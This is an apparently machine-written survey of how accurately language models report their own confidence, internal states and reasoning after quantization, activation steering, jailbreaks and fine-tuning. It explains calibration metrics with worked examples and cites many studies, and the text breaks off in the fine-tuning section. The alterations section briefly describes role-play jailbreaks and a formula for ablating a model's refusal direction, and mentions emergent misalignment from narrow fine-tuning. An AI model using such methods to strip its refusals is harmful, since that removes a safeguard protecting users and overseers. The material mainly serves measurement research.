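# How Language Models' Self-Reports Hold Up Under Quantization, Steering, Jailbreaks and Fine-Tuning

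## Kinds of self-report, kinds of alteration, and how accuracy is measured

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own knowledge, confidence, dispositions or internal state. People ask for self-reports because they can get an answer in plain words without access to the network's internals. Automated systems also use self-reports, for instance by passing a question to a stronger model or a person when the first model reports low confidence.

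Models usually change after they are evaluated. Operators compress them to fit cheaper hardware, companies train them further on their own data, researchers add signals to their internal activity, and some users write prompts designed to defeat their safety training. An accuracy figure for the original model's self-reports may not hold for the changed model, and checking this requires a definition of accuracy that suits the kind of report.

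Much of the research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were formatted properly.

### What a model can report on

Confidence in an answer is the easiest self-report to score. A researcher asks the model a question and has it state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 alongside the answer. Many papers call this verbalized confidence. Some studies ask for the number before the model answers, making it a forecast.

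Anyone with access to the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its response can compute token-probability confidence, which is the geometric mean of those probabilities over the response's n tokens: confidence = p(response | question)^(1/n). For example, a two-token response with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of √0.36 = 0.6. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula. The result is not a self-report, because it is computed without asking the model anything, but it is a natural comparison for self-reported confidence. The two measure different things, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns, and a study that reports "confidence" without saying which one it means is hard to use.

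*Position* (2026) treats even a model's confidence in a chemistry answer as introspective self-description, because the model has to describe its own expected performance. The paper also notes that the model cannot work out the correct value alone, since whether its answer is right depends on an outside answer key.

A model can also describe what it tends to do. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models questions such as whether their output on a given prompt would favour the short-term or the long-term option, then ran the same models on the prompts and compared the results. Before any training on such questions, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. On datasets left out of the training, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% before training to 49.4% after. Even trained models failed to beat the guessing baseline on questions about long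 outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Broader tendencies, like a general taste for risk, are harder to check because a single run is not enough to establish them.

The third subject is a present internal state, meaning what is going on in the network while it produces the answer. Fluent talk is weak evidence here because models learn from text that includes demonstrations of introspection, so they can produce convincing descriptions of an inner life whether or not anything inside matches. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore requires more than accuracy. The description must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only have learned the phrase. The causal route must also run inside the network.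 A model may recognise that someone has jailbroken it by rereading its own strange replies, which is useful, but any outside reader could do the same. Knowledge of its own state that a model could not get by reading its own text is called privileged access, and showing it takes controls that an accuracy score lacks.

### Four alterations

An alteration is a change that someone makes to a model, or to its input, after the model's evaluation.

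Quantization stores a model's weights, the numbers set in training, with less precision. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and quantization reduces this, often to 8 or 4. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. In a simple scheme, the software picks a step size for each block of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of it. With a step of 0.05, both 0.113 and 0.087 become 0.10. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to roughly 35. Quantization isn't meant to change the model's behavior, but the small rounding errors combine across layers and can change it anyway.

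Steering leaves the weights alone and acts on the activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token as the model runs. The experimenter adds a vector to them:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at a chosen layer, v is a direction that represents a concept or behaviour, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. One way to find v is by subtraction. Lindsey obtained a vector for "all caps" by subtracting a model's activations on a control prompt from its activations on a prompt in capital letters. A small α may have no visible effect, and at high strengths Lindsey's models often produced garbled text. Concept injection means steering with a vector for a concept, then asking the model whether it notices anything.

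A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something it was trained to refuse, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. It changes the model's input but not its weights. Someone with access to the network can get similar compliance by removing the "refusal direction", a direction in activation space that mediates refusals. For an activation h and a unit vector r along that direction, the edit is h' = h − (h·r)r, which removes the component of h along r.

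Fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's weights through further training. Narrow fine-tuning uses a small, specialised dataset, but it can change behaviour well outside the dataset's subject. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4o's behaviour also shifted on kinds of prompt that the training data did not include. The most worrying version is emergent misalignment, in which broadly harmful behaviour appears after narrow fine-tuning on flawed or harmful examples.

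### Why an alteration gives a ground truth

When a user asks an unaltered model what is on its mind, there is no known answer to check the reply against. Researchers cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation through conversation alone, which is why Lindsey used injection. An experimenter who alters the model knows what changed, when, and by how much, and can ask the same question with and without the change.

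Lindsey told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. The detection rate is the share of altered trials in which the model reports an alteration. Lindsey's 20% is a stricter measure, since the model also had to name the concept. The false positive rate is the share of unaltered trials in which the model reports an alteration. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that always answers yes has a detection rate of 100% and no self-knowledge. The number of control trials also matters, because zero false positives in 100 trials is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 3%.

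Researchers can check the other kinds of self-report in the same way. For confidence, they give the original and quantized models the same questions and score both with the same answer key. If accuracy falls, stated confidence should fall with it. For dispositions, they run the altered model and compare its behavior with its description of itself.

However, this ground truth covers only what the experimenter did, not everything that happened inside the network as a result. When Opus 4.1 correctly detects an injected concept and adds that the thought seems "overly intense", the experiment confirms the detection but not the intensity. Injection is also unlike anything in a model's training or normal use, and Lindsey acknowledges not knowing how far the results carry over.

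### Measuring confidence

A model has good calibration if its confidence matches its actual rate of being right: of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. Sort N answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers n_b:

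ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A calibration error of zero is perfect. The error depends somewhat on where the bins fall, so some researchers prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins. It is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief.

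Discrimination is a separate property. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model can have flawless calibration and no discrimination at all: as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, one that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes. (Some studies also report M-ratio, which adjusts discrimination for how accurate the model is.)

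An invented example shows how ECE and AUROC can differ. A model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Both groups match their stated confidence exactly, so ECE is 0. To calculate AUROC, we pair each of the 78 right answers with each of the 22 wrong ones, which makes 1,716 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 16 = 864 pairs, and another 708 are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (864 + 354) / 1,716 = 0.71.

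Suppose quantization leaves the model's stated confidence on each question unchanged, but now only 48 of the 60 answers in the first group and 18 of the 40 in the second are right. Accuracy in the two groups is 80% and 45%, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. AUROC falls only to 0.69, so the model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, even though it is now too high.

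Suppose instead that someone steers the original model towards sounding certain. It gives the same answers, 78 of them right, and states 90% confidence in each one.

| Invented case | Right at 90% | Right at 60% | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.150 |
| Quantized: answers worsen, confidence unchanged | 48 of 60 | 18 of 40 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.210 |
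| Steered: answers unchanged, confidence rises | 78 of 100 | none given | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.186 |

The two altered models have the same ECE but opposite faults. Quantization changed the model's accuracy without changing its stated confidence, and steering did the reverse. ECE alone cannot distinguish these failures, so accuracy has to be measured before and after the alteration, and AUROC also helps. The failures also call for different remedies. If stated confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones, a fresh set of marked questions is enough to relabel "90%" as "80%", but relabelling cannot restore that ranking if steering has pushed every answer to about the same confidence.

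Even if AUROC stays nearly steady, keeping an old confidence threshold can let more errors through. If a person reviews every answer below 90%, 6 wrong answers go unreviewed with the original model and 12 with the quantized one. The Brier score can also mislead, because it reflects both the quality of the answers and the accuracy of the self-reports. It rises by 0.06 after quantization, but a model that had perfectly adjusted its stated confidence, to 80% and 45%, would still score 0.195. Three quarters of the rise therefore comes from worse answers, and the rest from misreporting.

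Both failures also occur in reports of internal states. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", one reply read, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." An unaltered model would give the same denial, but the next sentence clearly shows the injection's effect. The opposite failure occurred in some "helpful-only" variants of production Claude models, which share a base model with the production versions but had different later training, meant to minimise refusals. These variants often claimed to detect injections when there were none. The different training had changed the report, but not the fact that nothing had been injected.

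Self-reports can also partly track a change in behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour without training the model on questions about the new behaviour. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

### How accurate unaltered models are

An alteration can only damage accuracy that the original model had, and that baseline varies widely between models. The broadest comparison is still by Tao and colleagues, who ran 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions. The ECE of stated confidence ranged from 0.025 to 0.782, and AUROC ranged from about 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.79. Very small models did worst. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode had the best ECE, but the team ran it in an 8-bit version, so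 the best-calibrated model in the baseline was already quantized.

Calibration and ranking were nearly unrelated across the 80 models. OpenAI's o1-mini had one of the better AUROCs, 0.776, despite a poor ECE of 0.218, while Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning had a good ECE of 0.075 but an AUROC of only 0.578. Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% of its scored answers right, so consistently high confidence was bound to look well calibrated on that test.

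The best newer models report their confidence more accurately than older ones, but several still do poorly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and found ECEs from 0.067 for GPT-5 to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Five of the 15 scored worse than 0.1875, the score a forecaster would get by guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well 33 models' confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on 1,500 questions from MMLU, an older and easier benchmark, and found AUROCs from 0.498 to 0.806. A model's overall score can hide large differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied and professional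 subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

The same stated confidence also means different things from different models. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which tested models on questions about satellite imagery, Gemini 3 Flash reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 reported at least 0.9 in 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of them. A rule that sends every answer below 0.9 to a human would refer almost all of Opus's runs and very few of Gemini's. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy on a question-answering test with clean evidence. Its answers in the top confidence band averaged 94.5% confidence, and 94.8% of them were right. In the band below, its confidence averaged 86.2%, but it was right on 13 of 20 answers.

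On very hard problems, even strong models' average stated probability can be far from their actual success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, its mean stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. ECE was 0.513, yet AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher against 5 of the other 70. The invented quantized model shows the same pattern in a much milder form, but here the model had not been altered. Nine successes are few for estimating how well the model ranks problems, and letting it choose its own problems invites overconfidence because it includes the ones it misjudges as easy.

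Selection also affects results on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark that accepted only questions that several frontier models had failed to answer correctly. Calibration errors (a root-mean-square measure related to ECE, in percentage points) exceeded 80 when the benchmark was first published. The most accurate entries on the leaderboard now have errors from 20 to 51.

Researchers dispute how much of this is self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. The link between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the items on which all the models agreed. This suggests that a model's confidence mostly tracks how hard a question is for models in general. If so, altering or damaging one model would normally leave its reported confidence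 unchanged. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), ten open-weight models forecast their accuracy before answering, and their stated confidence was essentially uncorrelated with accuracy until the researchers trained them for the task. This is probably a harder test than asking after the answer, as Tao and colleagues did, when the model can draw on its own working.

Most of these figures come from outside the companies that build the models. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets* (2026), the GPT-4 report was the last from a major frontier release to include calibration curves. Anyone studying the effect of an alteration therefore usually has to measure the original model first, using the same question format. Cacioli compared MMLU confidence scores with a separate test in which 20 of the models chose to keep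 or withdraw each answer, and found that discrimination on one did not predict discrimination on the other (a rank correlation of 0.00).

The software that extracts answers from a model's responses can also distort measured accuracy. In the first version of Cacioli's atlas, GPT-oss-120B had an AUROC of 0.530 and looked like an anomaly. The parser had failed to find a confidence value in 980 of its 1,500 responses and had filled in 50 each time. On the 518 usable responses that remained, the AUROC was 0.800. Tao and colleagues instead discarded unreadable responses, 17% of them on average. An altered model may well break the answer format more often than the original, and either policy can then make a change in formatting look like a change in self-knowledge.

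## Confidence and explanations before and after quantization

Most people who run a language model on their own hardware run a quantized copy. The copy usually scores about as well as the original on benchmarks, but the original's other test results may not hold for it. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared models with copies at 8 bits down to 2 and found that behaviour usually shifted even where accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) held steady. The question for self-reports is whether a model's confidence and explanations shift to match its new behaviour.

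### Why rounding changes uncertain answers first

A model choosing between two answers, A and B, computes a raw score for each, called a logit. The difference between the two logits is the margin m, and the probability of A is

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose rounding errors shift the margin by 0.2 towards B. On a question where the original margin was 0.1, the margin becomes −0.1, A's probability falls from 52.5% to 47.5%, and the answer flips to B. On a question where it was 3, A's probability falls from 95.3% to 94.3%, and the answer stays the same. Probabilities near 50% also move the most. A small change in the margin moves a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that change, which is more than five times as much at 52.5% as at 95.3%.

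On the first question, the model assigns a probability of 52.5% to its chosen answer both before and after the flip. If A is correct, the model is now wrong and the probability of the correct answer has dropped, but its confidence in its choice is unchanged. Studies of quantization differ in which of these numbers they record.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 altered copies of 19 open models and counted how often the top choice of next token changed. A choice flips when the shift runs against the leading token and exceeds its margin. Shifts ran against the leader about as often as in its favour, so for small shifts

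flip rate ≈ ½ × ρ(0) × average size of the shift

where ρ(0) is the density of margins near zero, or how common near-ties are. If 10% of choices fell in each unit of margin near zero and the average shift were 0.2, about 1% of choices would flip.

Felicio also found that standard compression methods affect the margins in much the same way as random noise of the same size. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, ran a similar check on Qwen3-0.6B. Rounding to 4 bits changed 51% of its answers, and random noise with the same average error changed between 45% and 68%.

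When a model is nearly tied between two options, flipping its answer has little effect on expected accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives its chosen answer a probability of 52.5% on each of 1,000 two-option questions, it will get about 525 right, and flipping every answer would lower that to about 475. In Khan and T's experiment, the 6-bit and 8-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B disagreed on 15.8% of 8,398 multiple-choice questions, yet the 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and the 8-bit copy 49.5%. Going from 8 to 6 bits changed 9.8% of the larger Qwen3-1.7B's answers and left its accuracy at about 67.5%. At 4 bits, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 36.8%. Both models are very small and the experiment used the simplest kind of rounding, so the effects would probably be much smaller in larger models.

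### What happens to confidence at 4 bits

In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024), Proskurina, Brun and colleagues compressed BLOOM, OPT, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B to 4 bits. These models have long been superseded. The compression method was GPTQ, which uses sample text to limit rounding error. The models chose among written-out answers, and their confidence in an answer was the probability they assigned to it. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, average confidence in the correct answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA and from 61.1% to 59.7% for Mistral. For BLOOM and OPT, it fell by a point or less. Calibration error generally rose, by about a tenth for LLaMA on HellaSwag, but it fell for some of the smaller models on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. In BLOOM and OPT, confidence changed most on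 questions where the original model had been unsure, as the two-option example predicts.

The effect looked smaller a year later in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), which measured the probability of the top answer in five models of up to 7 billion weights. This probability was usually only slightly lower at 4 bits than at 16, with some exceptions. LLaMA-2-7B's confidence fell by 13% on a set of toxic comments and by 11% on questions about everyday physics, Mistral-7B's by 10% on HellaSwag, and Qwen-7B's by 6% on film reviews. LLaMA-2-7B's drop in average confidence on the toxic comments was roughly appropriate, since its accuracy on them fell by 14%. Calibration error did not change consistently across models. It tended to fall in Mistral and to stay level or rise in the Qwen models.

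The broadest study seems to show the opposite. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) covered LLaMA-3 models with 1 to 70 billion weights, six quantization methods and precisions from 2 to 8 bits. It measured uncertainty mainly by the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. It then used AUROC to measure how well low entropy identified correct answers. Accuracy rose steadily with the total number of bits in a model, but reliability peaked in mid-sized models at 4 bits.

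Ayadi and colleagues compared models that take up the same total memory, so a 4-bit model is compared with a 16-bit model that has a quarter as many weights. Their finding can help someone decide how to fill a fixed amount of memory, but it does not isolate the effect of rounding on one model, so it does not show that quantizing a model makes its confidence more reliable. The curves also show only the best-performing method at each precision, which makes quantization look better.

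The decline at large sizes is also somewhat suspect. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 16-bit 70-billion-weight model answered more questions correctly than the 8-billion-weight model, but its AUROC was 0.503, no better than chance, compared with 0.715 for the smaller model. One possible cause is that the team averaged entropy over up to 20 generated tokens, so text after a short answer may have outweighed the answer itself. The 4-bit advantage did recur in two other model families, OPT and Qwen3.

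The same paper contains some mildly favourable evidence about a single model before and after quantization. When the team added typos, slang and emoji to the questions, 4-bit copies of LLaMA-3-8B made with three of the methods had a higher AUROC than the original.

Differences in metric explain much of the remaining disagreement. Proskurina and colleagues emphasise a drop in the probability of the correct answer, but their models' confidence in the chosen answers barely changed on HellaSwag, with LLaMA going from 96.8% to 96.5% and Mistral staying at 96.9%. This agrees with Singh and Sajjad, who also measured confidence in the chosen answer. AUROC can stay high even when a model becomes overconfident. Ayadi and colleagues also computed a Brier score, but over individual tokens, so it is not comparable with a calibration error over whole answers.

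Some of the damage shows up on any metric, at least in small models. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Qwen3-0.6B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.68 at both 16 and 4 bits, while its accuracy fell from 49% to 35%. ECE rose from 0.182 to 0.332. The invented quantized model in the previous section showed the same pattern with smaller numbers, but here the ranking also suffered, with AUROC falling from 0.68 at 8 bits to 0.56 at 4. Qwen3-1.7B held up better. Its ECE rose from 0.240 at 8 bits to 0.284 at 4, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75. The order of the answer options had a surprisingly large effect. When the smaller model's probabilities were averaged over four orders, ECE at 4 bits was only 0.087.

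ECE can improve while confidence becomes less useful. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, quantized two models that answer questions about images. They calculated coverage at 1% risk, the share of questions a model can answer if it answers only those it is most confident about and gets at most 1% of them wrong.

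| Model and precision | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B, 16-bit | 79.3% | 5.1 | 23.6% |
| Idefics3-8B, 4-bit | 78.1% | 5.2 | 18.0% |
| Idefics3-8B, 3-bit | 71.2% | 3.9 | 7.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16-bit | 83.0% | 3.5 | 42.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit | 82.5% | 3.7 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3-bit | 81.2% | 4.6 | 37.7% |

These figures are for a quantization method that uses sample images and text to limit the damage. At 8 bits, almost nothing changed. At 3 bits, Idefics3 had a lower ECE than the original model, but with errors limited to 1%, it could answer less than a third as many questions.

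Fresh labelled data can recover much of this loss. Kurz and colleagues trained a small separate network to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal representations and token probabilities. Using this network, the 4-bit Idefics3 reached 32.9% coverage, more than the original model reached with token probabilities alone. Khan and T used a simpler method. They fitted a logistic curve to half their questions, which cut the ECE of the 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B from 0.181 to 0.032 on the other half.

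*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) recalibrated the confidence threshold for each of three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. This kept the risk of error below the chosen limit of 10% in every case, but the models answered fewer questions as a result.

### A ranking that changed with precision

A model's confidence can be informative in some subjects but not in others, and an average over all subjects can hide this. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions on science, geography, history and arts at 16 bits and at roughly 5 bits. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

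The analysis comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people perform from how well they judge their own performance. A quantity called d′ (d-prime) measures how well an observer tells two cases apart, in units of standard deviation, with 0 meaning no ability at all. Here it stands for the model's performance on the questions themselves. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. Their quotient is the M-ratio:

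M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A value of 1 means that confidence is as informative as expected from task performance. Lower values mean it is less informative than that, and higher values mean it is more so.

| Domain | d′, 5-bit → 16-bit | Meta-d′, 5-bit → 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit → 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit → 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.365 → 0.461 | 0.493 → 0.663 | 1.352 → 1.436 | 0.619 → 0.643 |
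| Geography | 0.410 → 0.648 | 0.497 → 0.518 | 1.210 → 0.798 | 0.629 → 0.668 |
| History | 0.675 → 0.722 | 0.415 → 0.339 | 0.615 → 0.470 | 0.669 → 0.672 |
| Arts | 0.891 → 0.559 | 0.540 → 0.862 | 0.606 → 1.542 | 0.710 → 0.680 |

Arts ranked last of the four domains by M-ratio at 5 bits and first at 16 bits. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of ρ = 0.00 between the two precisions, though the ranks in the paper's own table give −0.20, which is no better a match. The order of the domains by AUROC was identical at both precisions (ρ = 1.00).

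Cacioli traces the reversal to the M-ratio's division of meta-d′ by d′, the performance measure. Performance shifted unevenly across domains, with d′ for arts 37% lower at 16 bits than at 5 bits and d′ for science 26% higher. A lower d′ raises the M-ratio even if confidence is no more informative than before. Dividing the 5-bit meta-d′ values by the 16-bit d′ values would by itself lift arts from last place to second. Arts climbed further because its meta-d′ also rose. Cacioli therefore recommends AUROC for comparisons across precisions.

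The finding came from a failed experiment. Cacioli had tried to improve the model's confidence in science, its weakest domain on an earlier set of questions at 5 bits. Training on 651 examples meant to raise confidence in correct science answers doubled the gap in average log-probability between right and wrong answers, from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′ for science did not improve, and none of the four preregistered hypotheses was supported. The evaluation had used 16-bit models because the software could not produce 5-bit versions of the trained ones, and at 16 bits science was not a weak domain by M-ratio.

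Quantization may not be the whole explanation, though. At the same 5-bit precision, science had the lowest M-ratio of the four domains on the earlier questions (0.788) but the highest on the 3,000 later ones (1.352). (The paper also states that arts came last on both sets, which contradicts its account of the diagnosis.) Since the M-ratio changed this much with the question set, it could easily differ between two precisions by chance.

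Low values of d′ make such swings likely. If the 5-bit d′ for science were 0.1 lower or higher, its M-ratio would be 1.86 or 1.06 instead of 1.35. It is also unclear how well d′ measures performance here, because at 16 bits the model was more accurate on science than on history (69.6% against 66.8%) but had a much lower d′ on science. The evidence that AUROC is stable comes from four domains in one model. Four domains can be ranked in 24 ways, so two rankings would match perfectly by chance about 4% of the time, and at 16 bits the AUROCs for history and geography differed by only 0.004.

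### Stated confidence

All the before-and-after results so far measure probabilities computed from outside the model rather than confidence the model reports itself. This is probably because models small enough for this kind of research seldom give useful answers when asked how confident they are. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

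Tao and colleagues included quantized versions among their 80 models. They compared three signals: the confidence a model states as a number, its token probabilities, and the hedging words in its reply ("probably", "might"), which a separate model scored. Hedging gave the best results overall, and they list quantization among the factors that affect all such estimates.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) provides the clearest direct comparison of stated and token-probability confidence. It tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that accepts images, on 100 photographs of food, each in a clean version and 18 degraded ones. For each image, the model had to choose one of four labels and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

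| Average over 19 conditions | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Quantization lowered the small model's accuracy by 1.6 points, but the number of confidence reports it gave fell by more than a third. It often replied with only a label, such as "Beignets", instead of the two lines specified in the prompt. The remaining reports separated right answers from wrong ones no worse than before quantization, when they were already close to useless. Their score on this rose from 0.56 to 0.61, but that is weak evidence of improvement because the two figures cover different sets of replies and each condition contained only about ten wrong answers.

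Some of the drop in the AUROC of token probabilities, from 0.95 to 0.80, may come from formatting, because the 4-bit model began some replies with "Answer:" and others directly with the food's name. After "Answer:", the probability of the food's name reflects the model's choice among foods. When the name comes first, the model could also have started with "Answer:", so a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the format rather than the food.

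In Ferdous's study, as in the work of Ayadi and colleagues, the larger 4-bit model beat the smaller 16-bit one. Ferdous did not run the 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits, so the results do not show how quantization affected it. The table below shows which studies had models state their confidence. None of the researchers asked a model whether it had been quantized, a question that requires detecting a change rather than judging an answer.

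| Study | Largest model | Confidence signal | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proskurina and colleagues | 13B | Probability of the correct and the chosen answer | No |
| Singh and Sajjad | 7B | Probability of the top answer | No |
| Ayadi and colleagues | 70B | Entropy and token probabilities | No |
| *Bits or permutations?* | 1.7B | Probability of the chosen option | No |
| Khan and T | 1.7B | Probabilities of the options | No |
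| Kurz and colleagues | 8B | Joint probability of the answer's tokens | No |
| Cacioli | 8B | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | No |
| Tao and colleagues | 671B | Token probabilities, stated number, hedging words | Yes |
| Ferdous | 7B | Average token probability, stated number | Yes |

There is therefore little evidence on how quantization affects the numerical confidence a model states. The only result with full before-and-after figures comes from a 2-billion-parameter model tested on pictures of food.

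### Explanations

A model's account of why it gave an answer is also a self-report, and the evidence on these accounts covers larger models. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights, using three quantization techniques at 4 or 8 bits. The models produced explanations in ordinary prose and counterfactuals, which are lightly edited versions of the input that should change the model's answer.

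The study measures the quality and faithfulness of explanations separately. It rates the quality of prose explanations by their similarity to human-written ones and by an automatic score that deducts points for errors. A good counterfactual must change the model's answer with few edits and still read naturally. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. One test of faithfulness inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Another test plants a bias in the examples that precede the question and checks whether the explanation mentions its influence. A third compares the parts of the input that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation.

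Quantization lowered the quality of explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 2.38%. The second figure appears to be an average over several tests, since faithfulness fell by 3.8% on the planted-bias test and by 1.6% on the inserted-word test. Larger models lost less faithfulness than smaller ones, but not much less quality. Prose explanations were more sensitive to quantization than counterfactuals.

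There were many exceptions in which fewer bits did not mean worse explanations. On a set of sentence pairs, the original Qwen2.5-7B's counterfactuals changed its answer 64.8% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a 4-bit copy. On a set of health questions, one 8-bit copy of the same model wrote explanations much further from the human ones than the 4-bit copy made with the same technique. No technique was best for accuracy, explanation quality and faithfulness together. The link between losing accuracy and losing explanation quality was weak, and in some cases negative, especially in the larger models, so an operator cannot infer from a stable benchmark score that the explanations are equally stable.

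Wang and colleagues also had 48 people rate explanations from three of the Qwen models for trustworthiness and coherence on a five-point scale. Ratings fell by up to 8.5% after quantization. The raters couldn't see the model's workings, so their scores measure how convincing the explanations were, not whether they were true. The team then had a language model rate the explanations in the same way, but its scores had little or no relation to the human ones, so an automatic judge would have been a poor way to detect the decline.

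## Confidence before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can shift a model's confidence much further than rounding can, because it changes the model's probabilities on purpose rather than by accident. Every chat model has already gone through fine-tuning. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which consists of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, usually followed by training on human preferences.

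In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model had an expected calibration error of 0.007 on part of the MMLU benchmark, compared with 0.074 for the post-trained model. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that turning a base model into an assistant makes it overconfident, but later fine-tuning on a particular task has much less consistent effects.

### Why confidence can rise without accuracy

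Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions with one correct answer and reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Suppose a model assigns 60% to its preferred option on two-option questions and is right 60% of the time. Its average loss on new questions is 0.67. If it assigned 90% instead, with the same accuracy, the loss would rise to 0.98. The loss function therefore favours probabilities that match how often the model is right.

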